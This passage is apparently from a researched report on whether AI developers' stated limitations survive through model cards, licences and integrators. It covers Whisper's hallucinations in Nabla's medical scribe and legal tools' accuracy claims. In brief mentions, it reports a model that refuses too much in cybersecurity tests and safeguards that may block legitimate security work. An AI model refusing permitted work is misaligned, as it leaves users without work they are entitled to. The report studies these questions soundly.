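Hosting also gives the developer data on actual use, because requests and answers pass through its machines, but contracts may limit what it can store or read. Like insurance claims, these data have gaps. The developer may see that a hospital's software is summarising patient notes, but not whether a doctor checks the summaries or what a salesperson promised the hospital.

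A developer that hosts its model is not obliged to act on what it sees. An integrator that misuses the model is also a paying customer, so the developer has the same conflict of interest as the fentanyl makers. No US agency both receives yearly reports on the use of general-purpose models and can order changes, as the FDA could for fentanyl. The fentanyl case suggests that such an agency would also need a deadline, and a threshold agreed in advance at which it must act. The FDA set no numerical target for the share of patients without opioid tolerance, so no figure automatically counted as failure.

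A developer that releases a model for download gives up both the checkpoint and the data. The integrator runs its own copy, so the developer never sees the requests and cannot recall the file. The developer can make people register or accept a licence first, but anyone who has the file can pass it on. If the Norwegian students had objected to Workado's advertising, they could have taken down their page, but the copy inside Workado's product would have kept working. The developer keeps only its rights under the licence, which help if it happens to learn of a violation.

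Many integrators rent a downloadable model from a cloud company that runs it for them. This preserves some control, because the cloud company can see the requests and refuse service. A rule that placed duties on companies that run models for integrators would cover this arrangement, but not integrators that use their own machines. Some have good reasons to do so, such as a hospital that doesn't want patient records to leave the building.

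The fentanyl programme covered every maker of these products, so a doctor who disliked the conditions could not get a similar fentanyl lozenge from a more lenient company. Even a strict host cannot reproduce that coverage, so an integrator can still switch to a less careful developer's model, much as some cisapride patients seem to have moved to metoclopramide.

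## Model cards and use restrictions in 232,270 open-model chains

When a developer releases a model for download, any limits it wants to set must go out with the file, in the model card and the licence. Researchers have counted how many cards describe any limitation, and have traced licences through thousands of pieces of software to see how many restrictions remain at the end.

### What model cards contain

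Mitchell and colleagues posted their proposal for model cards in 2018 and published it in 2019. Companies and individual developers adopted the idea voluntarily. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, reports that people Hugging Face asked about its model card template rated the risks section the longest and hardest to complete.

Chakraborti and colleagues examined 456,545 ready-to-use models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024. Developers had published test results for 15.9% of them and documented risks for 2.2%. The risk figure is fairly trustworthy for mid-2024 because Rao and colleagues found 2% a month later with a different method, but it may have changed since.

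As the site grew, the share of cards with a section on risks fell from 17.3% in October 2022 to 14% in July 2024. Of the cards that described an actual risk in 2024, 2,672 had text of their own and about 7,000 repeated another card. Some of this copying may be useful, because a person who fine-tunes a model and keeps its card passes on the original warnings. But those warnings may no longer fit the changed model, and Rao and colleagues did not separate careful copying from careless copying.

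Developers who test their models seem more willing to admit faults. Among 7,902 well-described open-source models, Chakraborti and colleagues found that those with published test results were much more likely to have documented risks. But among 789 models on Hugging Face's public ranking of language models, the higher scorers were less likely to have documented risks. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that a high score leads developers and users to assume a model works well everywhere. An integrator that picks a model from the top of such a ranking is therefore less likely to find a limitation to pass on.

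Even good model cards leave out some of the most likely harms. Rao and colleagues compared the cards with a public database of 869 incidents in which AI had caused harm or failed. Developers wrote mostly about bias, safety and technical limitations, while the largest share of incidents involved misinformation and malicious use. A developer can test for bias before release but can hardly know what an integrator's customers will try to do.

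### What the leading developers disclose

Most uploads to Hugging Face are obscure, so they show little about the large companies whose models are built into commercial products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 of these companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what information they had published. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, which kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to share, and fewer cooperated. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

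The companies disclosed much more about their rules than about their models' faults. All 13 published which uses they permit and forbid, and their average score was 69% for usage policies but 32% for risks. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated the risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good results help to sell a model, while published risks may invite lawsuits.

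The risk score is a rough guide to stated limitations. Earlier editions of the index scored limitations separately, but the 2025 edition merged them with risks and trustworthiness. A company could therefore score badly on risks even if it clearly tells customers that its model makes up facts.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were more open. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, although Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored 39. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on a model's risks when they build on it. If that is right, integrators have some power to make developers disclose limitations, at least when they are large enough for a developer to want their business.

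The index covers models from 2025, such as Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced. Newer scorecards still suggest that documentation is incomplete. *Silent Updates* (2026) gives nine developers an average of 44.4%, with Meta lowest and OpenAI highest. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scores 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU's AI Act and reports an average of 64.1%. The three averages are not comparable because the researchers asked different questions.

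*Silent Updates* also covers seven companies that host other developers' models. Their main gaps concern changes to the original model and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to cut running costs and can change its answers. An integrator that rents a model from such a host may rely on a card for a slightly different version.

### The same model in the card and in the advertisement

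OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and six days later expanded the section on alignment, meaning how far the model does what people intend. In a note on this change in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". On the Hindi version of its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the same model as the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. The page lists scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws, and promotes the model for the most difficult professional work. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

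A model can be better aligned than every rival and still fail in an untested setting. But someone writing a sales brochure for a product built on GPT-6 Astra will find the scores on the launch page and the caution in a technical document that few buyers open. No equivalent of the FDA's 2025 guidance for drug companies recommends that OpenAI put the caution beside the scores.

OpenAI's rules for customers also permit less than its advertising suggests. A law firm's software supplier that relied on the launch page's favorable claims about professional work could easily overlook the ban on tailored legal advice without a licensed professional.

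Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the model the company's most capable yet. Soon after, it explains that Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has safeguards that stop it from doing "certain tasks in high-risk, dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". An integrator that sells security software needs to know about these safeguards because its product may refuse legitimate work.

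In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic admits more plainly that the model "falls short of the levels of alignment shown by more capable recent models". It also reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" over the previous version, Sonnet 4.6, but that Sonnet 5 refuses too much in some cybersecurity tests and has become slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. The last point matters particularly to integrators, because they write the system prompts. The hallucination comparison is less useful to a hospital or law firm, which needs to know how often the model invents something. "Markedly improved" could describe a drop from 10% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

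All 13 companies in the 2025 index published their terms of use. Wan and colleagues note that such terms set out how liability passes between developers, deployers and users, which helps developers defend themselves in court. Developers therefore have a good reason to state their models' limits in the contract, whether or not anyone further down the chain learns of them.

### Following licences from dataset to application

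Limits written into a licence are easier to trace because licences have standard names that a computer can recognise. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) used these names to follow 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model.

Jewitt and colleagues started from the datasets that developers on Hugging Face list as training data for their models. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that mention those models, and analysed the code to confirm that each program loads the model. A tool called ScanCode read the licence in each program's files. This produced 294,012 possible chains. They removed models that no application used directly, then removed chains with a licence they could not classify. The remaining chains contained 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications.

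Each chain is one path, so a popular dataset counts many times. A single Wikipedia dataset starts 4,849 of the chains. The percentages therefore describe typical paths, not the behavior of a typical developer.

The researchers found 765 different licence entries and sorted the 270 they recognised into seven categories by what the licences require.

| Category | Examples | What it asks of people who reuse the work |
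|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence text and copyright notice |
| Copyleft | GPL, AGPL | Share the source of derived software on the same terms |
| Sharealike | CC BY-SA, LGPL | Keep the same terms on adapted versions |
| Machine-learning licence | OpenRAIL, Llama Community License | Avoid named uses, among other conditions |
| Restrictive Creative Commons | NonCommercial, NoDerivatives | Do not sell it, or do not alter it |
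| Public domain | CC0, Unlicense | Nothing |
| Unknown | Blank, "other" | Unclear, and the creator may have granted no rights |

The machine-learning licences matter most for stated limitations. Many of them let anyone download a model but forbid named uses, such as surveillance or medical decision-making. These use-restricted licences are the closest equivalent in open models to a hosted developer's usage policy.

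### Which licences survive

Only 37.7% of the chains had a known licence at every stage. The other 144,631 passed through at least one dataset, model or application in the unknown category. The creator of a dataset with no licence keeps all rights to it by default. Yet 88.8% of the chains that began with such a dataset continued to a model with a definite licence, which suggests permission that nobody had given. Jewitt and colleagues call this "license laundering". Ten percent of the unlicensed datasets, including well-known ones such as the ImageNet-1K image collection, caused about 90% of it at this step.

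The results for use restrictions come from the 87,639 chains in which every licence is known. Applications that used a model with a machine-learning licence carried a licence of the same kind in only 4.2% of cases and a permissive licence in 77.9%. Restrictions can disappear almost entirely, as with StarCoder, a widely used model that writes computer code. Of 321 applications built on it that had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's category of licence.

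By contrast, permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. No category with heavier obligations reached 7%. For example, 15,678 chains began with sharealike terms, and 739 still had them at the application.

The 95.1% figure overstates how careful developers are. Jewitt and colleagues checked only whether the licence categories matched, and because permissive licences are the usual choice for shared software, an application will often match its dataset by coincidence. The researchers suspect that developers who face conditions they cannot satisfy give their own work a permissive label or no label at all. This is a guess about motives, though it fits the numbers.

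Copyleft licences survived 39.0% of steps from model to application, roughly nine times the rate for machine-learning licences. Programmers have dealt with copyleft for decades, and companies use software that warns them when a component carries such terms. No similar tool tracks use restrictions from Hugging Face to GitHub. Software warnings may therefore matter more than the wording of the licence, as they seem to have done for cisapride. But copyleft survived only 0.9% of the earlier steps from dataset to model, so programmers' experience with it did not help there.

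The effect of this loss on people who use the application is less clear. An application's licence mainly covers its own code, and a developer may release that code under permissive terms without meaning to free users from the model's restrictions. Those restrictions may still be legally binding. A programmer can find the model's name in the code and look up its page, but someone who uses the finished product cannot trace the model this way. For the 314 StarCoder applications, Jewitt and colleagues say that no record of the prohibited uses survives.

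The study also missed much of the market. It covers licence labels chosen by the people who uploaded the models, not the full legal texts. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so the chains come from an unusually open minority, whose developers may follow licences better or worse than others. The applications are public projects on GitHub, so a commercial integrator such as Workado, which does not publish its code, would not appear. Commercial firms have lawyers who might read a licence, but Workado's handling of the students' test results gives reason to doubt that such firms are more careful.

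Jewitt and colleagues also excluded chains with entries they could not classify, which made up 12.2% of those left after the earlier filter. This removed some custom licences. They argue that the exclusion does not affect the main categories, because they recognised all the standard licences in them. But a developer with unusual concerns about its model may well write its own terms, and the study cannot show what happens to those terms downstream.

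### The closest test of whether text survives

A matching licence label does not show that anyone passed on the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, February 2026), an earlier audit by much the same team, looked for the text itself. It covered permissive licences, which require only that people keep the licence text and copyright notice.

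Most developers had not supplied the full licence text and a notice naming the copyright holder to begin with. Among 4,077 models labelled with one of three common permissive licences, 132 (3.2%) included both. The share was 2.3% for datasets and 74.2% for applications on GitHub. The researchers link this gap to site design. GitHub users customarily add a separate licence file, while Hugging Face lets uploaders choose a licence name in the card's settings.

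The researchers then searched for the copyright notices of the few models with complete paperwork in the applications that used them. They ignored punctuation and capitalization but otherwise looked for the exact wording. Of 2,104 links between a model and an application, 121 (5.75%) kept the notice. An application that credited the model in different words would have counted as a failure, so the true rate of acknowledgment is probably higher.

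Developers had therefore usually dropped a short line of text that the licence required and that took no effort to keep. The July study's 95.1% survival rate for permissive labels is consistent with this, because an application can have the same kind of licence as a model without including the model's notice.

Neither study shows how often stated limitations survive, and nobody seems to have measured that directly. The loss of licence conditions is only a proxy for the loss of limitations. It may overstate that loss, because an integrator gains nothing by repeating a copyright notice but could benefit from a warning that the model does badly on short texts. It may also understate it, because licences require people to keep their text and most model cards don't. Advertising also gives companies a reason to drop limitations, as it did for Workado.

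The February method could answer the question with some changes. Researchers could take the 2,672 cards with their own text on risks and look for the same warnings in the documentation and screens of applications built on those models. They would have to count paraphrases, which an exact search misses but a language model could now recognise. They would also have to check whether the integrator had fixed the problem, since leaving out a warning that no longer applies is not a loss.

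Jewitt and colleagues advise developers not to rely on licence labels for enforcement and to add contracts or controlled access. They want Hugging Face and GitHub to show the licences of a project's sources and warn of conflicts. An integrator could use a list of an AI product's components to see where a model came from. Standard formats for such lists exist, but nothing fills them in automatically.

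### Labels modelled on drugs and food

Ghassemi and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University propose drug-style labels for AI in health care that would cover more than approved uses. Ghassemi told MIT News that a label should state when, where and how a model is meant to be used. A model trained on records from before the Covid-19 pandemic may have learned different medical practices from one trained during it, and models tend to perform worse when a hospital elsewhere adopts them. Under Ghassemi's proposal, developers and deployers would write the first labels, and someone would validate the claims before anyone uses the product on patients. Federal health agencies could take part.

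That check would probably have stopped a company like Workado. But Ghassemi did not say who must give the hospital the developer's label, and did not give the integrator a role of its own. A hospital could write a careful label for a product without knowing what the underlying model's developer had found.

*"Nutrition Facts Labels" for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (Gerke, 2023) proposes a label for every AI medical device, modeled on food labels. Gerke gives the hypothetical example of a Black patient whose dermatologist checks her skin with a new AI tool. The tool misses an early melanoma because its maker trained it mostly on white skin, and its label doesn't mention this. The proposed labels would give 11 kinds of information, including indications for use, test results, details of the training data, and limitations and warnings. Labels for systems that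 keep learning would have to change as the systems do.

Gerke would put the label on the finished device, so it would reach consumers who buy a health app without going through a doctor. But an integrator may not have the information the label requires. In the 2025 Transparency Index, developers scored an average of 15% on describing the properties of their training data, and eight of the 13 disclosed nothing about them. An integrator that built a skin checker on a model from one of those eight could not fill in the training-data section for that model. A rule for device labels would therefore also need to require model developers to disclose this information, an issue that European and US documentation rules have begun to address.

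The *Applied Model Card Template* from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, comes closest to linking the documents. The template, a draft from November 2024, is a form for makers of health-care products. It has spaces for known risks and limitations and for settings where people should not use the product. An integrator would also name the underlying model in the entry "Foundation models used in application, if applicable". A hospital buying transcription software built on OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, for instance, could then look up Whisper's own card.

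The entry would work only if the hospital looked and the integrator kept the name and version up to date. CHAI does not ask the integrator to copy the developer's limitations onto the form, so a company could list only the risks it had noticed itself. A stricter form would require the integrator to list each of the developer's limitations and mark any that its own tests show it has overcome, with the results. A buyer could then see whether a warning was missing because the integrator had fixed the problem or because it had left the warning out.

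## Whisper in hospital transcription

OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in September 2022. A hospital that read its model card before buying transcription software would have found a fairly candid account of the model's limitations. The page for one later version, Hugging Face's *Whisper*, copies parts of OpenAI's original card, where OpenAI warns that the output may include "texts that are not actually spoken in the audio input". OpenAI suspects this happens because the model predicts the next word as well as transcribing the sound.

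OpenAI also recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", and urges anyone who deploys it to test it thoroughly in their own setting beforehand. Medicine is plainly a high-risk field, but it's arguable whether writing up a consultation is a decision-making context. OpenAI concedes on the same card that it cannot hold people to the intended uses once the model is released. It released Whisper under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence, so an integrator can ignore the recommendation without breaching the licence.

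OpenAI advised against medical use of Whisper. Microsoft offers the model to its cloud customers, but its catalogue entry, *openai-whisper-large*, only advises using it "with caution in high-risk domains". A customer who read only that entry would think medical use was acceptable with some care.

### Nabla's tool and the deleted recordings

The company Nabla built an AI scribe on Whisper. The software listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. An October 2024 Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using the tool. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

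Nabla's officials told the reporters that they knew Whisper could hallucinate and were working on the problem. They said the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare a transcript with what the patient had said. William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February over concerns about its direction, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Nabla relied on the clinician to edit and approve each note, but said this requirement could change.

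Burke and Schellmann did not report what Nabla's sales staff had told hospitals before they signed. In the months after their report, Nabla made confident statements to buyers. On its *Whitepapers* page, which has documents dated December 2024 and January 2025, the company credits "rigorous evaluation" for its "safe, ethical solutions" and says that it tests every change against recorded visits with reference transcripts. That describes a sensible process, but a hospital would also want to know how many errors the testing had found.

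### How often Whisper invented text

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provided the main evidence behind the news story. Schellmann co-wrote both, so they are not independent. The researchers used nearly 40 hours of recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds and ran each through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. Invented text tended to change between runs, so they looked for passages that differed from one run to the next and were longer than the human transcript, then checked these by hand.

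Whisper added invented text to 187 segments (1.4%) in at least one of the two runs. The rate per run was about 1.2%. The true rate may be higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Some added violence. When a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added a sentence about a "terror knife" and killings. Others invented names, family relationships or health problems, which would be the most dangerous kind in a medical record because they look plausible there. In one recording a man recalled insisting that nothing was wrong with him, and the transcript then mentioned "quite a handicap". A third group resembled online video, with phrases such as "Thank you for watching!"

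Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia, against 1.2% for the comparison group. Their recordings were 41% silence or background noise, against 15% for the comparison group, and Whisper was more likely to invent text when a larger share of a segment had no speech in it. Koenecke and colleagues expect the same problem for very old people and people speaking a second language, both of whom hospitals see in large numbers, though they did not test either group.

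### From one segment to a whole visit

The 1% rate applies to each ten seconds of speech, and a visit of about 17 minutes contains 100 such segments. If each segment has a 1% chance of containing an invented passage, the chance of at least one in the visit is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Counting only harmful inventions, at 0.38% per segment, the chance is about 32%.

The same calculation explains why engineers who talked to the Associated Press gave figures that look much higher than 1%. A University of Michigan researcher who studied public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts. An hour-long meeting contains 360 segments, and if each had a 1% chance of containing invented text, about 97% of such meetings would have at least one instance.

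Multiplying 0.99 by itself is valid only if the errors are independent, meaning that an invention in one segment doesn't make another more likely in the next. If the inventions instead all fell in a fifth of visits, where patients pause a lot or the room is noisy, and affected 5% of segments there, the average would still be one invention per visit. But only about 20% of visits would be affected, with an average of five inventions each.

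The errors probably cluster. The aphasia results suggest this, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the invented passages are systematic rather than random. Clustering would make 63% too high as an estimate of affected visits, but it would also concentrate the errors in particular patients' notes. A hospital that spot-checked a few dozen notes might find almost nothing wrong, even if its stroke patients' notes contained several invented passages each.

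The figure also comes from Whisper as it ran in spring 2023, and OpenAI has updated it since. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues re-ran the 187 segments that had produced invented text. Only 12 did so again, nine of them from people with aphasia. They then re-ran 250 segments chosen at random from the full set and found one new case of invented text.

### Nabla's reply

Two days after the news story, Nabla (2024) responded that it had built its own model because of Whisper's well-known limitations. It had spent three years and $5 million collecting and annotating 7,000 hours of audio from medical visits, which it used to train a version of Whisper modified to suppress hallucinations. The company said its model was more accurate on medical terms than any off-the-shelf speech engine.

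Nabla described further checks. A second system turns the transcript into a draft note for the patient's record, splits the note into single facts and uses a language model to check whether the transcript and the patient's other information support each one. Professional medical scribes evaluate every new version. The product reminds clinicians to review the note, which they do soon after the visit while they still remember it, and Nabla tracks their edits and complaints. Nabla does not keep audio by default, because clinicians had said that keeping it would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, but a clinician can save the audio of a particular visit if the employer allows it and the patient agrees. After 9 million visits, Nabla wrote, "hallucination has never been reported as a significant issue".

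This is a serious answer, and the retraining is probably its most important part. Other researchers have reduced Whisper's hallucinations by less expensive means. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80% on audio without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech.

The check on single facts compares the note with the transcript, so it can catch something that the note-writing system made up. But if the speech model has put an invented drug into the transcript, the transcript will support it, and only the patient's other records or the doctor's memory could show that it is wrong. Tracking edits has a similar gap. Nabla's *Raising the bar for AI-powered clinical documentation* explains that the company studies the scale and type of clinicians' changes to find what needs work. A clinician who doesn't notice an invented detail won't edit it, so this method misses the errors that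 reach the record. For the same reason, the lack of complaints after 9 million visits is weak evidence.

On 30 October, Nabla (2024) said its model was "immune to the specific issues observed in Whisper" in the study. It had run the 187 segments in which Whisper hallucinated through its own model, and reviewers who checked the output three times found no hallucinations.

This test was not very hard to pass. Koenecke and colleagues had tried speech systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies on the same 187 segments, and none of the systems made up comparable text. By the end of 2023, Whisper itself failed on only 12 segments. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes another model derived from Whisper, which added nothing harmful on these recordings but got stuck repeating itself on ten. Nabla's clean result shows that it had fixed faults others had already found, but a new model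 may fail on other audio.

The sample was also small. Even if the 187 segments had been chosen at random, finding no errors in them would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%, higher than the 1.4% that Koenecke and colleagues found for Whisper. Nabla could have tested all 13,140 segments or, better, a few thousand new ones from medical visits. It promised to publish the test code and update the post, but in 2026 the post still contained that promise and no code.

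### Speech models since then

Speech models from other developers now also invent text on a scale that Koenecke and colleagues believed in early 2024 was peculiar to OpenAI. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer models on recordings of noise, for which the right output is no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The researchers' own model, trained to recognise when the sound was too uncertain, still wrote text for 4.5%.

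In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper large-v3 still produced text for 86.88% of clips without speech. They cut this to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals. An earlier test by Barański and colleagues found a rate of 40.3% for the same version, which shows how much the results depend on the clips used. None of these figures is a rate for medical visits, where people are talking most of the time, but visits do include quiet stretches while the doctor examines the patient or types.

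Other developers also train models on Whisper's transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) gives Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper as examples, and argues that a defect in Whisper is therefore "not contained to Whisper". These models don't necessarily inherit Whisper's defects. *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than the original on long recordings. Still, an integrator may need to read the model card of a model it doesn't use directly.

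### What the trials and audits of AI scribes found

The best evidence on Nabla's finished product comes from a trial that began a week after the news story. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual way of working for two months. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while DAX users showed no clear change. Both groups reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average scores of 2.8 for Nabla and 2.7 for DAX on a five-point scale. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

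These scores are the doctors' impressions, so they cover only the errors that doctors noticed, and they don't separate invented content from omissions. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that the trial was short and took place at one academic centre. Nabla announced the results under the headline *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), which is accurate but mentions only the benefit.

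Nabla was more open about errors in its model card of November 2025. MedOne Systems' *IRM Requirements* (2026), which checks the card against a list of risk-management requirements, reports an average accuracy of 95% and a warning that the system may misinterpret complex medical terms when the audio is poor. Every week, an outside firm audits samples of notes for hallucinations, omissions, wrong information, misplaced information and confusion between speakers. The audits produce "5% risk findings" on average, but MedOne Systems does not explain what the 5% is a percentage of. If it means five notes in a hundred, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one flagged draft daily.

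A year earlier, Nabla had used the word "immune", though only about the faults in one study. Its own auditors now check for hallucinations every week, as a careful company should, but even that limited use of the word is hard to reconcile with those checks.

Other AI scribes have similar faults. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six, and all of them left things out. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that doctors in one medical group found hallucinations and omissions infrequent, but considered the tool safe only if someone examined each note. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, doctors at a Dutch-speaking heart clinic describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, the Dutch for plant care. It also advised a patient who had described past cancer treatment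 to "continue chemotherapy". Doctors are more likely to miss the second mistake because it reads like ordinary medical advice.

Some results are better. In a second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, the notes scored between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5 on every measure of quality, according to Consultant360. The errors also have to be weighed against time savings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted scribes spent about 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than those who did not. A hospital that strictly followed OpenAI's recommendation would forgo that benefit.

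The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed how the Canadian province had approved 20 companies' AI scribes for doctors to buy. Each company had received the same two simulated consultations and sent back the notes its system wrote. Nine systems invented content, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

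The province approved all 20 products anyway. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. There was no minimum for accuracy, so a company could have scored zero on it and still passed. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but companies produced the notes in their own offices and could have run the recordings several times, so the products may well be less accurate than the results suggest. The audit gives only combined totals for the 20 products. A working group of the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. At the time of the audit, the province did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed them.

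### Patients and the courts

Besides the clinician, the patient is often the only person who could spot an error. Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that Rebecca Green, an Australian, agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe. After kidney stone surgery, she read in the urologist's letter to her family doctor that she was taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which the letter suggested might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not explain the error beyond blaming dictation or transcription. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that the letter could affect her case.

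Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe by September 2026, though a doctor and lawyer Brady interviewed cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, however they produced them. A patient suing over an invented statement would need proof of the real conversation, but the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington judge treated the recordings as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes.

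Legal pressure over privacy pushes companies to delete audio sooner. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, November 2026) reports a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital. The families allege that the hospital let Abridge, another scribe company, take recordings to improve Abridge's products. A hospital's lawyers could reasonably conclude that deleting recordings is safer, but the hospital would then lose its best means of checking the notes. Nabla's option to keep the audio of selected visits with consent is a better compromise, but a clinician has to choose it before knowing whether anything went wrong.

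### Where the warning was lost

OpenAI's warning reached Nabla intact. Nabla acted on the part about invented text but, strictly speaking, disregarded the advice about high-risk domains by building a medical product. However, OpenAI had also asked users to test Whisper in their own field, and Nabla did much more of this than Workado, which did none. Its position resembles that of a doctor who prescribes off-label with some evidence of their own. Nabla later rated the clinical risk as low in its card because the software makes no medical decisions. This fits OpenAI's wording about "decision-making contexts", but doctors, including those who read the notes later, do make decisions from them.

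The "immune" claim of October 2024 comes closest to contradicting the stated limitation. It concerned Nabla's model, which did differ from Whisper, and Nabla had some evidence for it. But 187 old failures could not support the word "immune", and consumer law can require a seller to have better evidence, as it did in Workado's case. Some of the limitation was also dropped. In the CHAI registry, where hospitals can compare products, the out-of-scope settings field in Nabla's entry covers only patients' consent to the recording. It does not mention noisy rooms, patients who pause a lot or a speech model's tendency to invent text.

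It is hard to tell how often clinicians disregard the reminder to review each note. The arrangement relies on the doctor much as the learned intermediary doctrine does, except that the doctor is checking a text against memory at the end of a visit, possibly with the next patient waiting.

Before October 2024, a hospital that knew Nabla's tool was based on Whisper could have read about Whisper's limitations in OpenAI's public model card. From February of that year, it could also have read the study by Koenecke and colleagues, which warned that an invented drug could do harm in patient notes. No public document at the time reported how often Nabla's own model failed. In its 2026 post *Beyond the Model Card*, Nabla encourages hospitals to ask vendors better questions instead of just collecting more information.

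The hospital could also have measured the error rate during a pilot by keeping the audio of 300 visits, with patients' consent, and paying someone to compare each note with the recording. The sample could have included some stroke patients and people speaking a second language. If none of the 300 notes contained invented text, the true rate would probably be below 1% of visits. At 17 minutes a visit, the recordings would take about 85 hours to listen to.

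## Legal research tools and Pieces Technologies: accuracy claims put to the test

A hospital that bought Nabla's scribe in 2024 could not look up its speech model's error rate, because Nabla had not published one. Lawyers had more information about their AI tools. That spring, researchers at Stanford and Yale tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, and compared the results with the companies' advertising.

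When a lawyer asks a question, the tools search the company's legal database for cases and statutes that seem relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, appears to run on OpenAI's GPT-4, so Thomson Reuters was acting as an integrator.

Retrieval should reduce invented answers, and legal research companies advertised that it nearly eliminated them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said in an interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

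### What 202 questions showed

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to each tool and to GPT-4 without a legal database. They registered the questions publicly beforehand to show that they hadn't picked ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first marks and agreed with 85% of those marks.

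The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no sources for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
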